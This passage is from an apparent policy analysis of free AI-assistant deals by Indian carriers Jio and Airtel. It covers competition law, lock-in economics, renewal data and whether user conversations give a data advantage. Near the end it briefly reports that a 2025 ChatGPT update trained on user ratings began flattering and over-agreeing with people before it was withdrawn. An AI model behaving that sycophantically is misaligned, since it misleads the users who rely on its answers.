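The machine SIMs also explain why some headlines contradict each other. Airtel added slightly more connections than Jio in October, 2.62 million against 2.57 million. But among ordinary mobile users, Jio added nearly 2 million and Airtel only 200,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jio Leads Mobile Subscriber Race* (2026).

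Broadband is the most relevant column because an assistant needs an internet connection, and Jio has almost half. That is far above the 6.4% share of wireless subscribers that kept it from being found dominant in 2017. But Airtel is a strong competitor, and customers can switch. TRAI's *Highlights of Telecom Subscription Data at the end of July 2026* (2026) reports 15.98 million requests in one month to switch carriers while keeping the same number, or about 1.4% of consumer SIMs. The CCI could find Jio dominant, but that is far from certain. It could not instead find Jio and Airtel dominant together, because Indian law does not recognise joint dominance by independent companies.

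A carrier's share also overstates how many customers a deal takes from rivals. At most about 268 million Jio customers could qualify for Gemini. If 40% of them activated it and half of those used no other assistant, rivals would lose access to about 54 million people. That is under 5% of India's consumer SIMs but about 20% of the roughly 274 million people who may have been using assistants in January 2026, so the outcome of a case could depend on which total the authority uses. The activation rate and the share using no other assistant are assumptions, which an authority could replace with data from Jio, Google and a survey.

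### Exclusivity and other ways to reach users

Section 3(4) of the Competition Act covers agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain, including exclusive distribution. The CCI must find that an agreement has an appreciable adverse effect on competition, but it does not have to find dominance, as it does for predatory pricing.

Airtel's exclusivity would be a weak case because it restricts Perplexity, not Airtel. It could therefore hurt Jio, Vodafone Idea and BSNL, but they can seek other AI partners, as Jio did. A clause forbidding Jio to promote any assistant except Gemini would be more serious, though neither Jio nor Google has announced one. The CCI would have to read the contract, and should also look for payments that rise if Jio promotes only Gemini, since these could have the same effect as a ban.

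Rivals don't need a carrier to reach a phone. Anyone can download ChatGPT from an app store, and it became the most used assistant in India without a carrier deal like Jio's, which is the best evidence against foreclosure. Carriers can still change what people download. Suri and Kathuria report in *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition* that Perplexity overtook ChatGPT and Gemini to become the most downloaded app in Apple's store after the Airtel launch, though both rivals were still available to download.

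The app stores are not entirely neutral, because Google owns the main one on Android phones. If Google made rival assistants harder to find or install there, the Jio deal would matter more, because rivals would lose both the carrier and the app store as routes to users.

### Who owns shares in whom

Google's 7.73% stake in Jio Platforms is the figure from before the company's share sale, and any new shares sold to the public would reduce it. In January 2022 Google also agreed to buy 1.28% of Airtel for $700 million. An assessor should use the current figures from each company's latest shareholding statement.

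These stakes are too small to explain a free subscription. If a Jio customer upgrades and pays ₹135 more a month, Google's share is about ₹10 even if the whole amount is profit, which is less than the lowest estimate of the serving cost, ₹15. The shareholdings also don't seem to have determined which assistant Jio promoted. Meta's affiliate owned more of Jio Platforms than Google did, but Jio gave away Gemini rather than a Meta product.

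The rights attached to a shareholding can matter more than its size. Singh and Singh, two law students at Maharashtra National Law University, explain that since 2023 India's merger rules have treated "material influence" over another company as control. They cite a case where the CCI fined Goldman Sachs over a holding of only 3.81% in Biocon Biologics, which came with veto rights and access to board information. So the CCI should check whether Google can veto Jio's decisions or see its plans with other AI companies. If Google learned through its shareholding what OpenAI had offered Jio, it could outbid OpenAI without an exclusive contract.

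### Gemini contracts in the United States

An American court has restricted how Google distributes Gemini. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying for exclusive default positions on phones and browsers. In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, he barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also barred it from making a Play Store licence conditional on installing Gemini.

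Mehta included Gemini because he saw AI assistants as possible competitors to search and did not want Google to use the same contracts to win the new market. A Google executive had testified that the company began paying Samsung in January 2025 to install Gemini on its phones. Mehta did not ban such payments, partly because losing them could hurt the recipients.

His final judgment in December 2025 limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed in February.

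Judge Mehta's decision rests on Google's monopoly in American search, so it does not settle anything about Jio. It is still a useful model because he distinguished paying for distribution from preventing a distributor from dealing with others. Under a rule like his, Google could give Jio's customers free Gemini subscriptions but could not stop Jio from also offering them ChatGPT.

### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

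The European cases concern Meta's move to shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, where people could already chat with assistants from OpenAI and others. In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service starting in January 2026, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app.

Italy's competition authority began investigating the placement of Meta AI in WhatsApp in July 2025. It widened the case in November to cover the new terms, and in December ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy during the investigation. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, because waiting for a final decision could do lasting damage to smaller rivals. Meta said in March that it would let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp in Europe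 for a year, for a fee.

Meta's conduct looks more exclusionary than either Indian deal. Meta removed rival assistants from an app that people open many times a day, while Jio gave its customers an extra assistant and left the others on their phones. The two cases would be more alike if a carrier blocked or slowed a rival assistant, or if Jio made Gemini the only assistant that could work inside Jio's apps.

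### The Indian debate and the CCI's study

Suri and Kathuria, a lawyer and an economist, think carriers could become gatekeepers that choose the winners in AI. They compare the Airtel offer with Microsoft's bundling of Windows Media Player and cite research on "status-quo bias", the tendency to stay with whatever is already on a device. They also doubt the deal helps a small challenger, since Perplexity relies on other companies' models and has Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among its investors.

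The comparison with Microsoft is weaker than it seems because Media Player came with Windows, while Airtel customers had to claim Perplexity. Status-quo bias would favour Perplexity only after people had made it their usual assistant.

Singh and Singh are less concerned. They say the bundle does not coerce Airtel customers, who need not sign up, and note that ChatGPT and Gemini are still available. They also cite *Meru Cabs v. Ola/Uber*, in which the CCI declined to act against exclusivity agreements because people could use several platforms. They would object if a dominant carrier made one assistant the default and gave it faster or free data. Their view seems the better reading of the Indian deals so far, although that depends on how many people use several assistants.

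The CCI has not ruled on a carrier deal. Its October 2025 study of the AI industry, *Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, covers tying and bundling, mostly by large technology companies that build AI into search engines, browsers, operating systems and cloud services. The CCI accepted that this bundling speeds up AI adoption but wrote that it makes entry harder for smaller competitors. It also listed exclusive partnerships as a possible risk.

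The start-ups surveyed complained most about getting what they need to build AI. Data availability was a barrier for 68% of them, the cost of cloud services and a shortage of talent for 61% each, and funding for 56%. Only 22% saw a possibility of AI-driven predatory pricing. These answers suggest carrier promotions are not the main obstacle for most Indian AI companies, though start-ups that sell to businesses would have little reason to mention them.

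The CCI proposed that companies audit their own AI systems for breaches of competition law. Abhineet Nayyar argued in ProMarket that self-audits and enforcement after the fact come too late in digital markets, where a company can win users early by taking losses and then expand through bundling. He favours ex ante rules like those in India's draft Digital Competition Bill. A self-audit would be of little use for carrier deals, because it examines how a company's algorithms behave, and any foreclosure would come from the contract.

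## Measuring lock-in when the free period ends

A carrier deal can take users from rivals for a year or more without lasting damage, because the rivals can try to win those users back once the subscription costs money. How easily they can do that depends on why people stay. The free period was a useful trial for users who stay because the assistant is good, but those who stay because leaving is a nuisance can end up paying more, or getting a worse product, than competition would otherwise allow.

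### Low prices followed by high ones

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) sets out the standard two-period model. Suppose two companies offer equally good assistants, serving a customer costs either company ₹500 a year, and switching takes time and effort that the customer values at ₹300. In the second year, the company that already has the customer can charge almost ₹800 and make almost ₹300, because the rival can't profitably charge less than ₹500 and the customer would also have to switch. Both companies expect this, so in the first year they undercut each other until the price reaches about ₹200, where the ₹300 loss cancels out the later profit.

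| Switching cost | First-year price | Second-year price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹0 | ₹500 | ₹500 | ₹1,000 |
| ₹300 | ₹200 | ₹800 | ₹1,000 |
| ₹500 | ₹0 | ₹1,000 | ₹1,000 |
| ₹700 | ₹0 (competition would push it to −₹200) | ₹1,200 | ₹1,200 |

If the switching cost is ₹500 or less, the customer pays ₹1,000 over the two years. The first-year price is below cost, but Farrell and Klemperer do not consider it predatory. Whether the customer expects the price rise also makes no difference, because the companies compete for the later profit either way.

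At ₹700, the companies would have to pay the customer ₹200 in the first year to compete away all the later profit. Since they can't profitably pay people to use an assistant, they charge nothing. The customer then pays ₹200 more than in a market without switching costs, and the company keeps the difference.

By the earlier estimates, serving an Indian user costs ₹15 to ₹120 a month, or ₹180 to ₹1,440 a year. In this model, competition makes the first year free if the user's switching cost is at least that high. Someone who has spent a few evenings teaching an assistant about their work could easily have a switching cost of ₹180. The theory therefore predicts a free year under ordinary competition with moderate switching costs, so an authority can't infer much from one until it sees what the company charges afterwards.

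### When customers lose overall

Customers can also lose when the price doesn't reach zero. Farrell and Klemperer point out that companies may spend the expected profit on advertising and marketing instead of lower prices. Similarly, if an AI company pays a carrier to promote its assistant, some of that profit goes to the carrier, and customers get it back only if competition forces the carrier to cut the price of its plans.

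A low first-year price followed by a high second-year price itself wastes some value. In the example with a ₹300 switching cost, a customer who values the second year at ₹650 gives up the assistant at ₹800, although serving them would cost only ₹500. In the first year, someone who values the assistant at ₹250 takes it at ₹200, although it costs ₹500 to provide. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) gives the example of a printer sold below cost with expensive ink, which encourages people to buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little.

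A company can also keep the price the same and lower the quality. For an assistant, this could mean a weaker model, tighter limits or more advertising. A promise to keep charging ₹399 would not protect subscribers from any of these.

Customers differ, unlike in the simple model. Those who cancel on the last free day pay nothing, so the company has to recover its costs from those who stay. If many of them stay only because leaving is difficult, the least attentive customers cover the cost of everyone else's free year.

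The model also assumes that a company can charge new and existing customers different prices. When it has to charge everyone the same, a company with many existing customers tends to keep its price high, because a cut would lose it money on all of them. Farrell and Klemperer call such companies "fat cats", and their high prices make it easier for a small newcomer to win people who haven't chosen a product yet. Free offers limited to new sign-ups remove much of this advantage. Google and OpenAI could give subscriptions to first-time users without cutting the list price for anyone else, which made it harder for a new Indian assistant to win the customers who are normally easiest to win.

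Klemperer reports that switching costs raise companies' profits in most theoretical models, but he found little convincing evidence from real markets. Estimates of switching costs are sometimes surprisingly large. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study in which households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. A competition authority therefore shouldn't dismiss switching costs just because downloading another assistant takes a minute.

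### What a user loses by leaving

A user may have several reasons to stay with an assistant, but not all of them are reasons to pay for it. When a free subscription ends, the user can usually keep using the free version of the same app, with their old conversations still there.

| What the user may lose | Cost of moving to a rival | Does it push the user to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Old conversations don't carry over by themselves | Hardly, because the free version keeps them |
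| Memory of the user's job, family and preferences | The user has to explain these again | A little, if the paid plan remembers more |
| Stored files | The user has to download them and upload them elsewhere | Yes, if they exceed the free storage allowance |
| Habit | The user has to learn another app and how best to phrase requests | Hardly, because the free version works in much the same way |
| Remaining free months | None, because the user can try a rival and keep the free plan | No, but they tie a Jio customer to a qualifying Jio plan |

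Stored files are probably the strongest reason to pay after the Jio offer ends. Google AI Pro includes cloud storage, and Google stops accepting new files and email for accounts over their storage limit. Customers who have filled the extra space with photographs may renew at ₹1,950 a month, or buy a cheaper storage plan from Google, even if they have no interest in Gemini. An authority should therefore count renewing customers who use Gemini separately from those who use only the storage.

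A free subscription gives customers less reason to stay with their carrier as its end date approaches. Someone who values Gemini at ₹200 a month would lose ₹2,000 by leaving Jio with ten free months left, but only ₹200 with one month left. Meanwhile, the history and memory that tie them to Gemini keep building up.

People who use several assistants face lower switching costs because they already know how to use the others. The Indian offers may have increased the number of these people. Between July 2025 and January 2026, an Airtel customer could have claimed both Perplexity Pro and ChatGPT Go, and someone with SIM cards from both carriers could have claimed Gemini as well. Farrell and Klemperer note that when learning is the main switching cost, companies that hold sales at different times create a group of customers who can move freely, which makes later competition tougher.

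Moving stored conversations and memories to another assistant is getting easier. Users can download their ChatGPT conversations as a file, and Google Takeout does the same for Gemini. Anthropic lets people paste memories from another assistant into Claude. Even without these tools, a user can ask the old assistant to write down what it knows about them and give the text to the new one. That summary is enough for someone who wants the new assistant to know their job and preferences, but less useful for someone with two years of project notes.

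An AI company could measure how much stored history keeps subscribers from leaving by giving a random group a one-click way to send theirs to a rival. If that group left no more often than other subscribers, history was probably not what kept people there.

### Perplexity's users and revenue

Airtel's offer provides the first real evidence because it began and ended before the others. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reported estimates from two app-tracking firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures. The table uses Sensor Tower's figures for India.

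| Period | Downloads | Monthly active users |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025, before the offer | 5.4 million | 2.6 million on average |
| July 2025 to January 2026, offer open | 56 million | 22 million at the peak in October |
| February to July 2026, closed to new users | 3.3 million | about 14 million in July |

The offer caused most of the growth in downloads. Appfigures estimated that daily downloads rose from about 11,200 before the offer to nearly 223,000 in its first week, while downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly level. A general rise in interest in AI would have lifted their downloads too.

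When the offer closed, downloads of Perplexity's app fell by more than 90%, but usage fell much less. Even if everyone who downloaded the app from February to July 2026 was a new user and still active, they would account for only 3.3 million of July's 14 million users, so the other 10.7 million or so must have had the app before February. Perplexity kept many of the people the offer brought in, and in July it had over five times as many users as before the offer.

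July's usage isn't yet evidence that people stay when they have to pay. The earliest free Perplexity subscriptions through Airtel ended on 17 July 2026, and the last will end in January 2027. Nearly all of July's users with an Airtel subscription still had it free for most of that month. The 37% fall from the October peak happened while the subscription was free, so price can't explain it. Many people probably tried Perplexity because it was free and then lost interest.

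From February to mid-August 2026, after Airtel's free offer had closed to new sign-ups, Perplexity's revenue from its Indian app was about 60% higher than while the offer was open, according to Sensor Tower. Part of that increase may have come from new customers who now had to pay, rather than from people who had taken the free year. Between 18 July and 12 August, after the first free subscriptions had ended, average daily revenue was 9% higher than in the previous 30 days.

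Perplexity's revenue from its Indian mobile app is also small. Appfigures estimated net monthly revenue at $34,000 in January 2025, $70,000 in December and $156,000 in July 2026. At $17 a month, and allowing for app stores that keep up to 30%, July's revenue would equal 9,000 to 13,000 monthly subscriptions, or fewer than one in a thousand of the app's monthly users.

About five million Airtel customers claimed the subscription in the first three weeks. In the earlier calculation, Perplexity needed 2% of free users to renew to break even at the lowest estimate of its costs. That would be 100,000 people paying $17 each, or $1.7 million a month, about eleven times the app's revenue in July. Either far fewer than 2% renewed, or most of those who did paid outside the app stores. The second explanation is plausible because Perplexity asked Airtel customers for their card details through its own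 billing system, and app-store estimates would miss those payments. The revenue figures are therefore weak evidence for either a high or a low renewal rate.

### Willing payers and people who forgot

Because Perplexity began requiring a card and renewing subscriptions automatically in January 2026, Sensor Tower can't tell people who chose to renew from people who forgot to cancel. It also can't separate former Airtel users from other subscribers.

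The card requirement also changes who is left to renew. Tarun Pathak of the research firm Counterpoint told Padmanabhan that it shows Perplexity which users are serious about paying. He also said that many Indians don't like to add card details because they worry about forgetting and being charged. Some people who would have paid for another year may have left in January for this reason. Those who entered a card were more likely to want the product, but also more likely to pay for it by accident.

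Suppose 100 people take the free year and 30 of them enter a card. At the end of the year, 18 of those 30 cancel and the company charges the other 12, including 5 who had forgotten about the subscription. The company could report a renewal rate of 40% (12 of the 30 with cards) or 12% (12 of the original 100), though only 7% of the original 100 decided to pay. It would have an incentive to publish the 40% figure.

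An authority could use the company's records to distinguish fairly well between subscribers who chose to pay and those who forgot to cancel. The simplest check is whether people used the assistant in the month before the charge and the month after it. Someone who last opened Perplexity in November 2025 and paid for it in August 2026 probably forgot. Refund requests and the share of people who make a second monthly payment would also help, since many who forgot would notice the first charge on their bank statement. Indian banks must notify customers before a recurring card payment, which should make accidental renewals less common than in countries without such a rule.

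To tell whether subscribers who deliberately renew like the product or feel stuck with it, an authority would have to look at what they do when a rival improves or cuts its price. Satisfied and locked-in subscribers will both stay when nothing changes, but the satisfied ones should be quicker to leave for something better.

### ChatGPT Go as a comparison

Renewals of ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI gave away without a carrier, are another source of evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that OpenAI had introduced the plan in India only that August, so a few subscribers were already paying for it when it became free in November. If they renew much more often than people who first tried Go during the free year, the giveaway mostly attracted people who were less willing to pay.

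The first free subscriptions came up for renewal on 4 November 2026, and OpenAI had published no renewal figures by early December. The November payments would be hard to interpret because they include everyone who forgot to cancel. The earliest subscribers' second payment was due on 4 December, so the figures for December and January should be more informative.

Even with good data, comparing Go's renewal rate with Perplexity's would not isolate the carrier's effect. Go costs less than a third as much as Perplexity Pro, and ChatGPT was already the most popular assistant in India, so either could explain a higher renewal rate for Go.

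A better comparison would be between ChatGPT Go subscribers on Jio and those on Airtel. Both groups received the same offer from OpenAI, but many Jio customers have Google AI Pro free until at least the end of April 2027, so they will have a free alternative when OpenAI starts charging them ₹399 a month. If Jio customers on qualifying plans renew Go at clearly lower rates than similar Airtel customers, the Jio deal is probably taking paying customers from OpenAI. Airtel customers' free Perplexity subscriptions complicate the comparison, but most will have ended by the time Go renewals are due. OpenAI could do this analysis by asking a sample of subscribers which carrier they use.

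### An experiment with search engines

No one has run a controlled experiment on free AI subscriptions, but there is a good one on search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it, and 1,461 people remained until the end. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

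| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

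Asking Google users to choose a search engine had almost no effect, so they were not staying just because changing a setting was difficult. Trying Bing had a large effect. Of those who accepted $10 to use it for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it when the payments stopped. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

The people whose default the researchers changed were the most likely to stay with Bing, although they were paid to use it for only two days. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. More of them also stayed partly because more accepted the offer in the first place, with 81% accepting the two-day offer, compared with 58% for the two-week offer at $10.

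The payment needed to change people's behaviour varied widely. Paying users $1 raised Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, and $10 raised it to 64%. Even at $25 the share was only 74%, so about a quarter of searches stayed with Google.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that changing the setting costs users less than one cent. If everyone paid attention and knew how good both products were, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market because most people prefer it. Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

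### Applying the experiment to assistants

The Indian offers combine two of these treatments. A free year that ends unless the user signs up again is like the paid trial, because the user has to make a decision, while one that renews automatically is more like the changed default. The experiment suggests that automatic renewal will keep more people, and that a substantial share of the extra users will be people who didn't get round to cancelling. The effect should be weaker for subscriptions than for search engines, because users are charged for a subscription and can see the charge on their bank statements.

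The results also suggest that a free trial does more for a lesser-known product. After the researchers paid Bing users to try Google, 16% of their searches were on Google, about the same as the 18% among Bing users who had only made an active choice. Bing users already knew what Google was like. Similarly, Indians probably learned more about Perplexity from Airtel's offer than about ChatGPT from OpenAI's. This favours the Airtel deal, since a challenger that people underestimate can become a stronger competitor once they have tried it.

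Several differences limit the comparison. The participants were Americans on desktop computers, with more education and higher incomes than average, while most Indians use assistants on their phones. A search engine also holds little that a user would miss, so the estimate of under one cent doesn't measure what people lose by abandoning a year of conversations with an assistant. But Google users in the experiment did about 98% of their searches on Google, whereas people who already use several assistants can compare them without being paid to. The experiment also lasted only two months, while a free period of twelve or eighteen months gives people more time both to form habits and to get bored.

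The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of the results on each page. People noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. If users of assistants react as weakly, a company could switch to a cheaper model after the free period and lose few people. But people may notice a bad answer from an assistant more than a useful link that has moved down the page, so an authority could test this.

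Allcott and colleagues also evaluated requiring Google to share its search and click data with Bing. Using Bing's records for almost 44,000 new search terms, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model, Google's market share would stay at 88.9%, because most people would never find out that Bing had improved and those who did would hardly respond. The change would be worth about one cent a year to each user. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative, because they studied only new search terms and had to make strong assumptions to separate the effect of data from other changes.

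## Judging whether the extra users give a lasting data advantage

In the search-engine experiment, Google's data improved Bing's results so slightly that Bing gained almost no users. Critics of the Indian deals expect data to matter more for AI. The Leaflet's *"Free AI" for data* describes the Airtel offer as an exchange of users' queries and personal data for a free assistant. If those queries improved Perplexity or Gemini, the better product would attract more users, who would supply more queries. Rivals could then keep falling behind after the free periods end.

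This loop, often called a data flywheel, works only if the free users have conversations that the company would not otherwise have seen and the company is allowed to train on them. Those conversations must then improve the model in a way that rivals can't cheaply copy, and enough people must notice the improvement and switch assistants because of it.

### Learning across users and about one user

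*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, distinguishes two ways a company learns from customers. Across-user learning pools many people's data to improve the product for everyone, such as when an assistant gets better at understanding questions in Tamil. Within-user learning uses one person's data to improve the product only for that person, such as when the assistant remembers that they teach chemistry.

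Across-user learning can protect a leader because it improves the product even for people who have never used it. A newcomer has to charge less, or offer something else, until it has enough data to catch up. Within-user learning makes the leader's existing customers harder to win over, because the assistant's memory creates a switching cost. It doesn't help the leader attract new customers, since neither company knows anything about them yet.

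Across-user learning stops protecting the leader once extra data no longer improves the product much. Hagiu and Wright gave two examples in a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*. A smart thermostat needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on, so Nest, which sold the first one, soon faced strong competitors. Driver-assistance systems keep improving with more data for much longer, because rare situations on the road matter a lot.

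Rare cases matter because extra data is more useful there than on common questions. If a company wants to know which of two answer styles users prefer overall, 10,000 ratings give a margin of error of about one percentage point, and a rival with a hundred times as many ratings learns almost nothing more that is useful. But if the preference differs across India's 22 officially recognised languages and 1,000 topics, there are 22,000 separate questions, and 10,000 ratings average less than one per question.

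| Ratings collected | Margin of error, one question for all users | Ratings per language and topic | Margin of error for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 point | Fewer than 1 | No useful estimate |
| 1 million | 0.1 points | 45 | 15 points |
| 100 million | 0.01 points | 4,545 | 1.5 points |

The larger company has an advantage in the last column. The gap is smaller in practice, because a model that learns to explain fractions in Hindi can apply much of what it learned to explaining them in Marathi.

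### Whether the offers bring new conversations

A free subscription adds data only if the person uses the assistant more than they otherwise would have. People who used the free version of Gemini were already supplying Google with conversations before Jio gave them the paid one. Many others claimed a subscription and rarely used it.

Google would gain little from the number of new users alone. If the Jio offer brought 50 million new people to an app with a billion users, Google would have about 5% more conversations, and margins of error like those in the table would shrink by only 2.4%. Perplexity's monthly users in India grew about fivefold, which would cut its margins of error for Indian users by more than half. The case for a data advantage is therefore stronger for Perplexity than for Google, unless Jio's customers ask about things that Google's other users don't.

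Comparing Jio customers on either side of the ₹349 threshold would also show how many extra conversations the offer brought, but no company has published such a comparison.

### Permission to train on the conversations

All three companies train on consumer conversations by default and let users opt out. Their general consumer terms, described below, also cover Indian accounts.

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
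|---|---|---|---|
| Default for adults | Training on | Training on | Training on |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Keep activity" | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "AI data retention" |
| What refusing costs | Gemini loses its connection to Gmail and Drive, and some features that carry out tasks | No loss of features listed | Core features keep working |
| Older conversations | Users can delete them, but Google keeps those its reviewers have read for up to three years | Refusal covers new conversations only | Refusal covers new data only, and Perplexity cannot remove what it has already collected |

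Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets out the Gemini terms, but the information on the default comes from an earlier version (Google, 2025), which described the activity setting as on for anyone aged 18 or over. Jio's offer was open only to adults, so everyone who claimed it was in the group whose data Google trains on by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not Go, though the company's general policy covers all its services for individuals.

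Opting out of training does not always keep a conversation from being used. If a user opts out but later rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google may use the feedback together with the previous 24 hours of chats.

Gemini users lose the most by refusing to let their chats be used for training. A Jio customer who wants an assistant to search their email has to either let Google train on their chats or use another product. None of the companies publishes how many Indian users refuse. The share is probably small, since people rarely changed their default search engine, and an authority could get the exact number from the companies' records.

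Google and Perplexity have the same default for training on conversations from free and paid consumer accounts, so giving away the paid plan doesn't get either company any extra permission. It may lead to longer and more demanding conversations, which are probably more useful for training than simple questions.

Because Perplexity relies on other companies' models, those companies could also learn from its users. OpenAI does not train by default on what business customers send to its models, so Perplexity can use GPT models without giving OpenAI its data advantage. But a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in March 2026 alleges that trackers on Perplexity's home page gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). If the allegation is true, two of Perplexity's largest competitors could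 see the data that was supposed to give it an advantage.

### What the carrier receives

Jio customers must sign in with a Google account to activate the offer, according to Jio (2025). Google's help page, *Learn about third-party Google One subscriptions*, explains that anyone who activates a plan through a carrier agrees to let Google tell the carrier whether they are a member. The carrier needs this membership status, which doesn't include what people ask Gemini, to start, change or stop the plan. The customer can end the sharing only by cancelling.

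Carriers can also give customer data to the AI company. In the United States, Verizon gives Google the phone number or email address of customers who add Google AI Pro to their plan. If Jio did the same, Google could link a subscription to a phone number, which it often already has. Google (2026) warns in its subscription terms that a plan bought through another company may carry that company's own conditions, so an authority should also read Jio's terms and the contract.

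Perplexity writes that it shares personal data only with service providers, such as payment processors, or when the law requires it. If so, Airtel would not receive users' conversations. A carrier can usually see that a phone is connecting to an assistant, but encryption hides the content. Carriers therefore seem unlikely to build their own data advantage from these deals.

### India's data protection rules

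India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies that rely on consent to explain what data they want and why. Consent must be specific and informed, and people must give it through a clear action, such as ticking a box, and be able to withdraw it just as easily. A setting that allows training on users' data by default does not fit these requirements well. Companies might argue that another part of the Act lets them use data that people volunteer for a stated purpose, as long as those people have not objected. Courts have not yet decided whether training a model could count as such a purpose.

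These duties are not yet in force. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months to comply. According to Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*, the notice and consent provisions start in May 2027. Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives the date as 13 May, and a Delhi government table gives 14 May. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that an earlier phase began in mid-November 2026, when companies could start applying to become consent managers, services that let people give and withdraw permission in one place.

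The first Jio subscriptions end about two weeks before the consent duties start, and all of Airtel's will have ended months earlier. The companies will therefore have collected most of the data from these offers before those duties apply.

The Act could even help Google and OpenAI keep an advantage. If people consented before it took effect, a company that has sent them a notice can keep using their data until they withdraw consent. Google and OpenAI may therefore keep much of the data they collected by default, though it is uncertain whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as consent. An Indian start-up that launches in June 2027 may have to ask every user first.

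### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have learned from their users for longer than AI assistants have. *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning* (Yoganarasimhan, 2020) used records from a large search engine to test how much a person's own history improves their results. Reordering the results to suit each user raised clicks on the top result by 3.5% and cut the average error in predicting which position people would click by 9.4%. The results kept improving as a user's history got longer. This within-user learning would help a search engine keep its existing users but not attract new ones.

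Evidence is mixed on whether data from some users improves the product for others. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines kept their records for less time, as when Yahoo went from thirteen months to three. They found little sign that results became less accurate, which suggests that the older records added little.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues compared Google with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* They found that a small company's algorithm could produce results about as good as Google's when it had enough data, and that the difference in quality came from less popular searches. In the American case against Google, Judge Mehta cited an analysis of the distinct phrases people typed into Google and Bing on desktop computers, in which 93% of the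 phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

These findings fit together reasonably well because the value of more data depends on how common a query is. A search engine soon learns which page people want when they type "Airtel recharge", and a million more clicks don't improve that result. But it may see a question about a rare crop disease in one district only once a year, and for queries like that, the company with more users keeps its lead.

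An assistant depends less than a search engine on having data from earlier users who asked the same question. A language model can answer a new question about a crop disease using farming manuals in its training data. Google's advantage in rare searches should therefore be somewhat weaker for Gemini.

### Learning from chats

Chats also give a less clear signal than clicks, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large public collections of conversations for useful signals, such as a user asking for clarification or pointing out a mistake. Training on what the users said helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

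Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had better results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used people's follow-up messages to rewrite poor answers, and trained a model to use a person's earlier conversations to predict what they would like. Both methods beat strong alternatives at following instructions and at adapting to individuals. Some of this gain again comes from within-user learning.

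The clearest example of usage data improving a model comes from programming. The code editor Cursor suggests the next lines of code and records whether the programmer accepts them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day and retrains its model on the responses several times a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. This is the flywheel working as its proponents describe. But Cursor gets a yes or no to each suggestion within seconds, while a student who asks Gemini about photosynthesis rarely gives such clear feedback.

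More feedback can also make an assistant worse. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had more users than any other assistant company, added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for ChatGPT's main model. The model began flattering people and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the ratings had weakened the signal that had kept this behaviour in check.

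Conversations can improve a model, but only when a company can tell good answers from bad ones. An authority could test whether the Indian users helped by asking a company to train one version of a model with their conversations and one without. Indian speakers would then compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This would cost far less than training a frontier model from scratch, because companies usually use such conversations in the later stages of training.

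### Conversations in Indian languages

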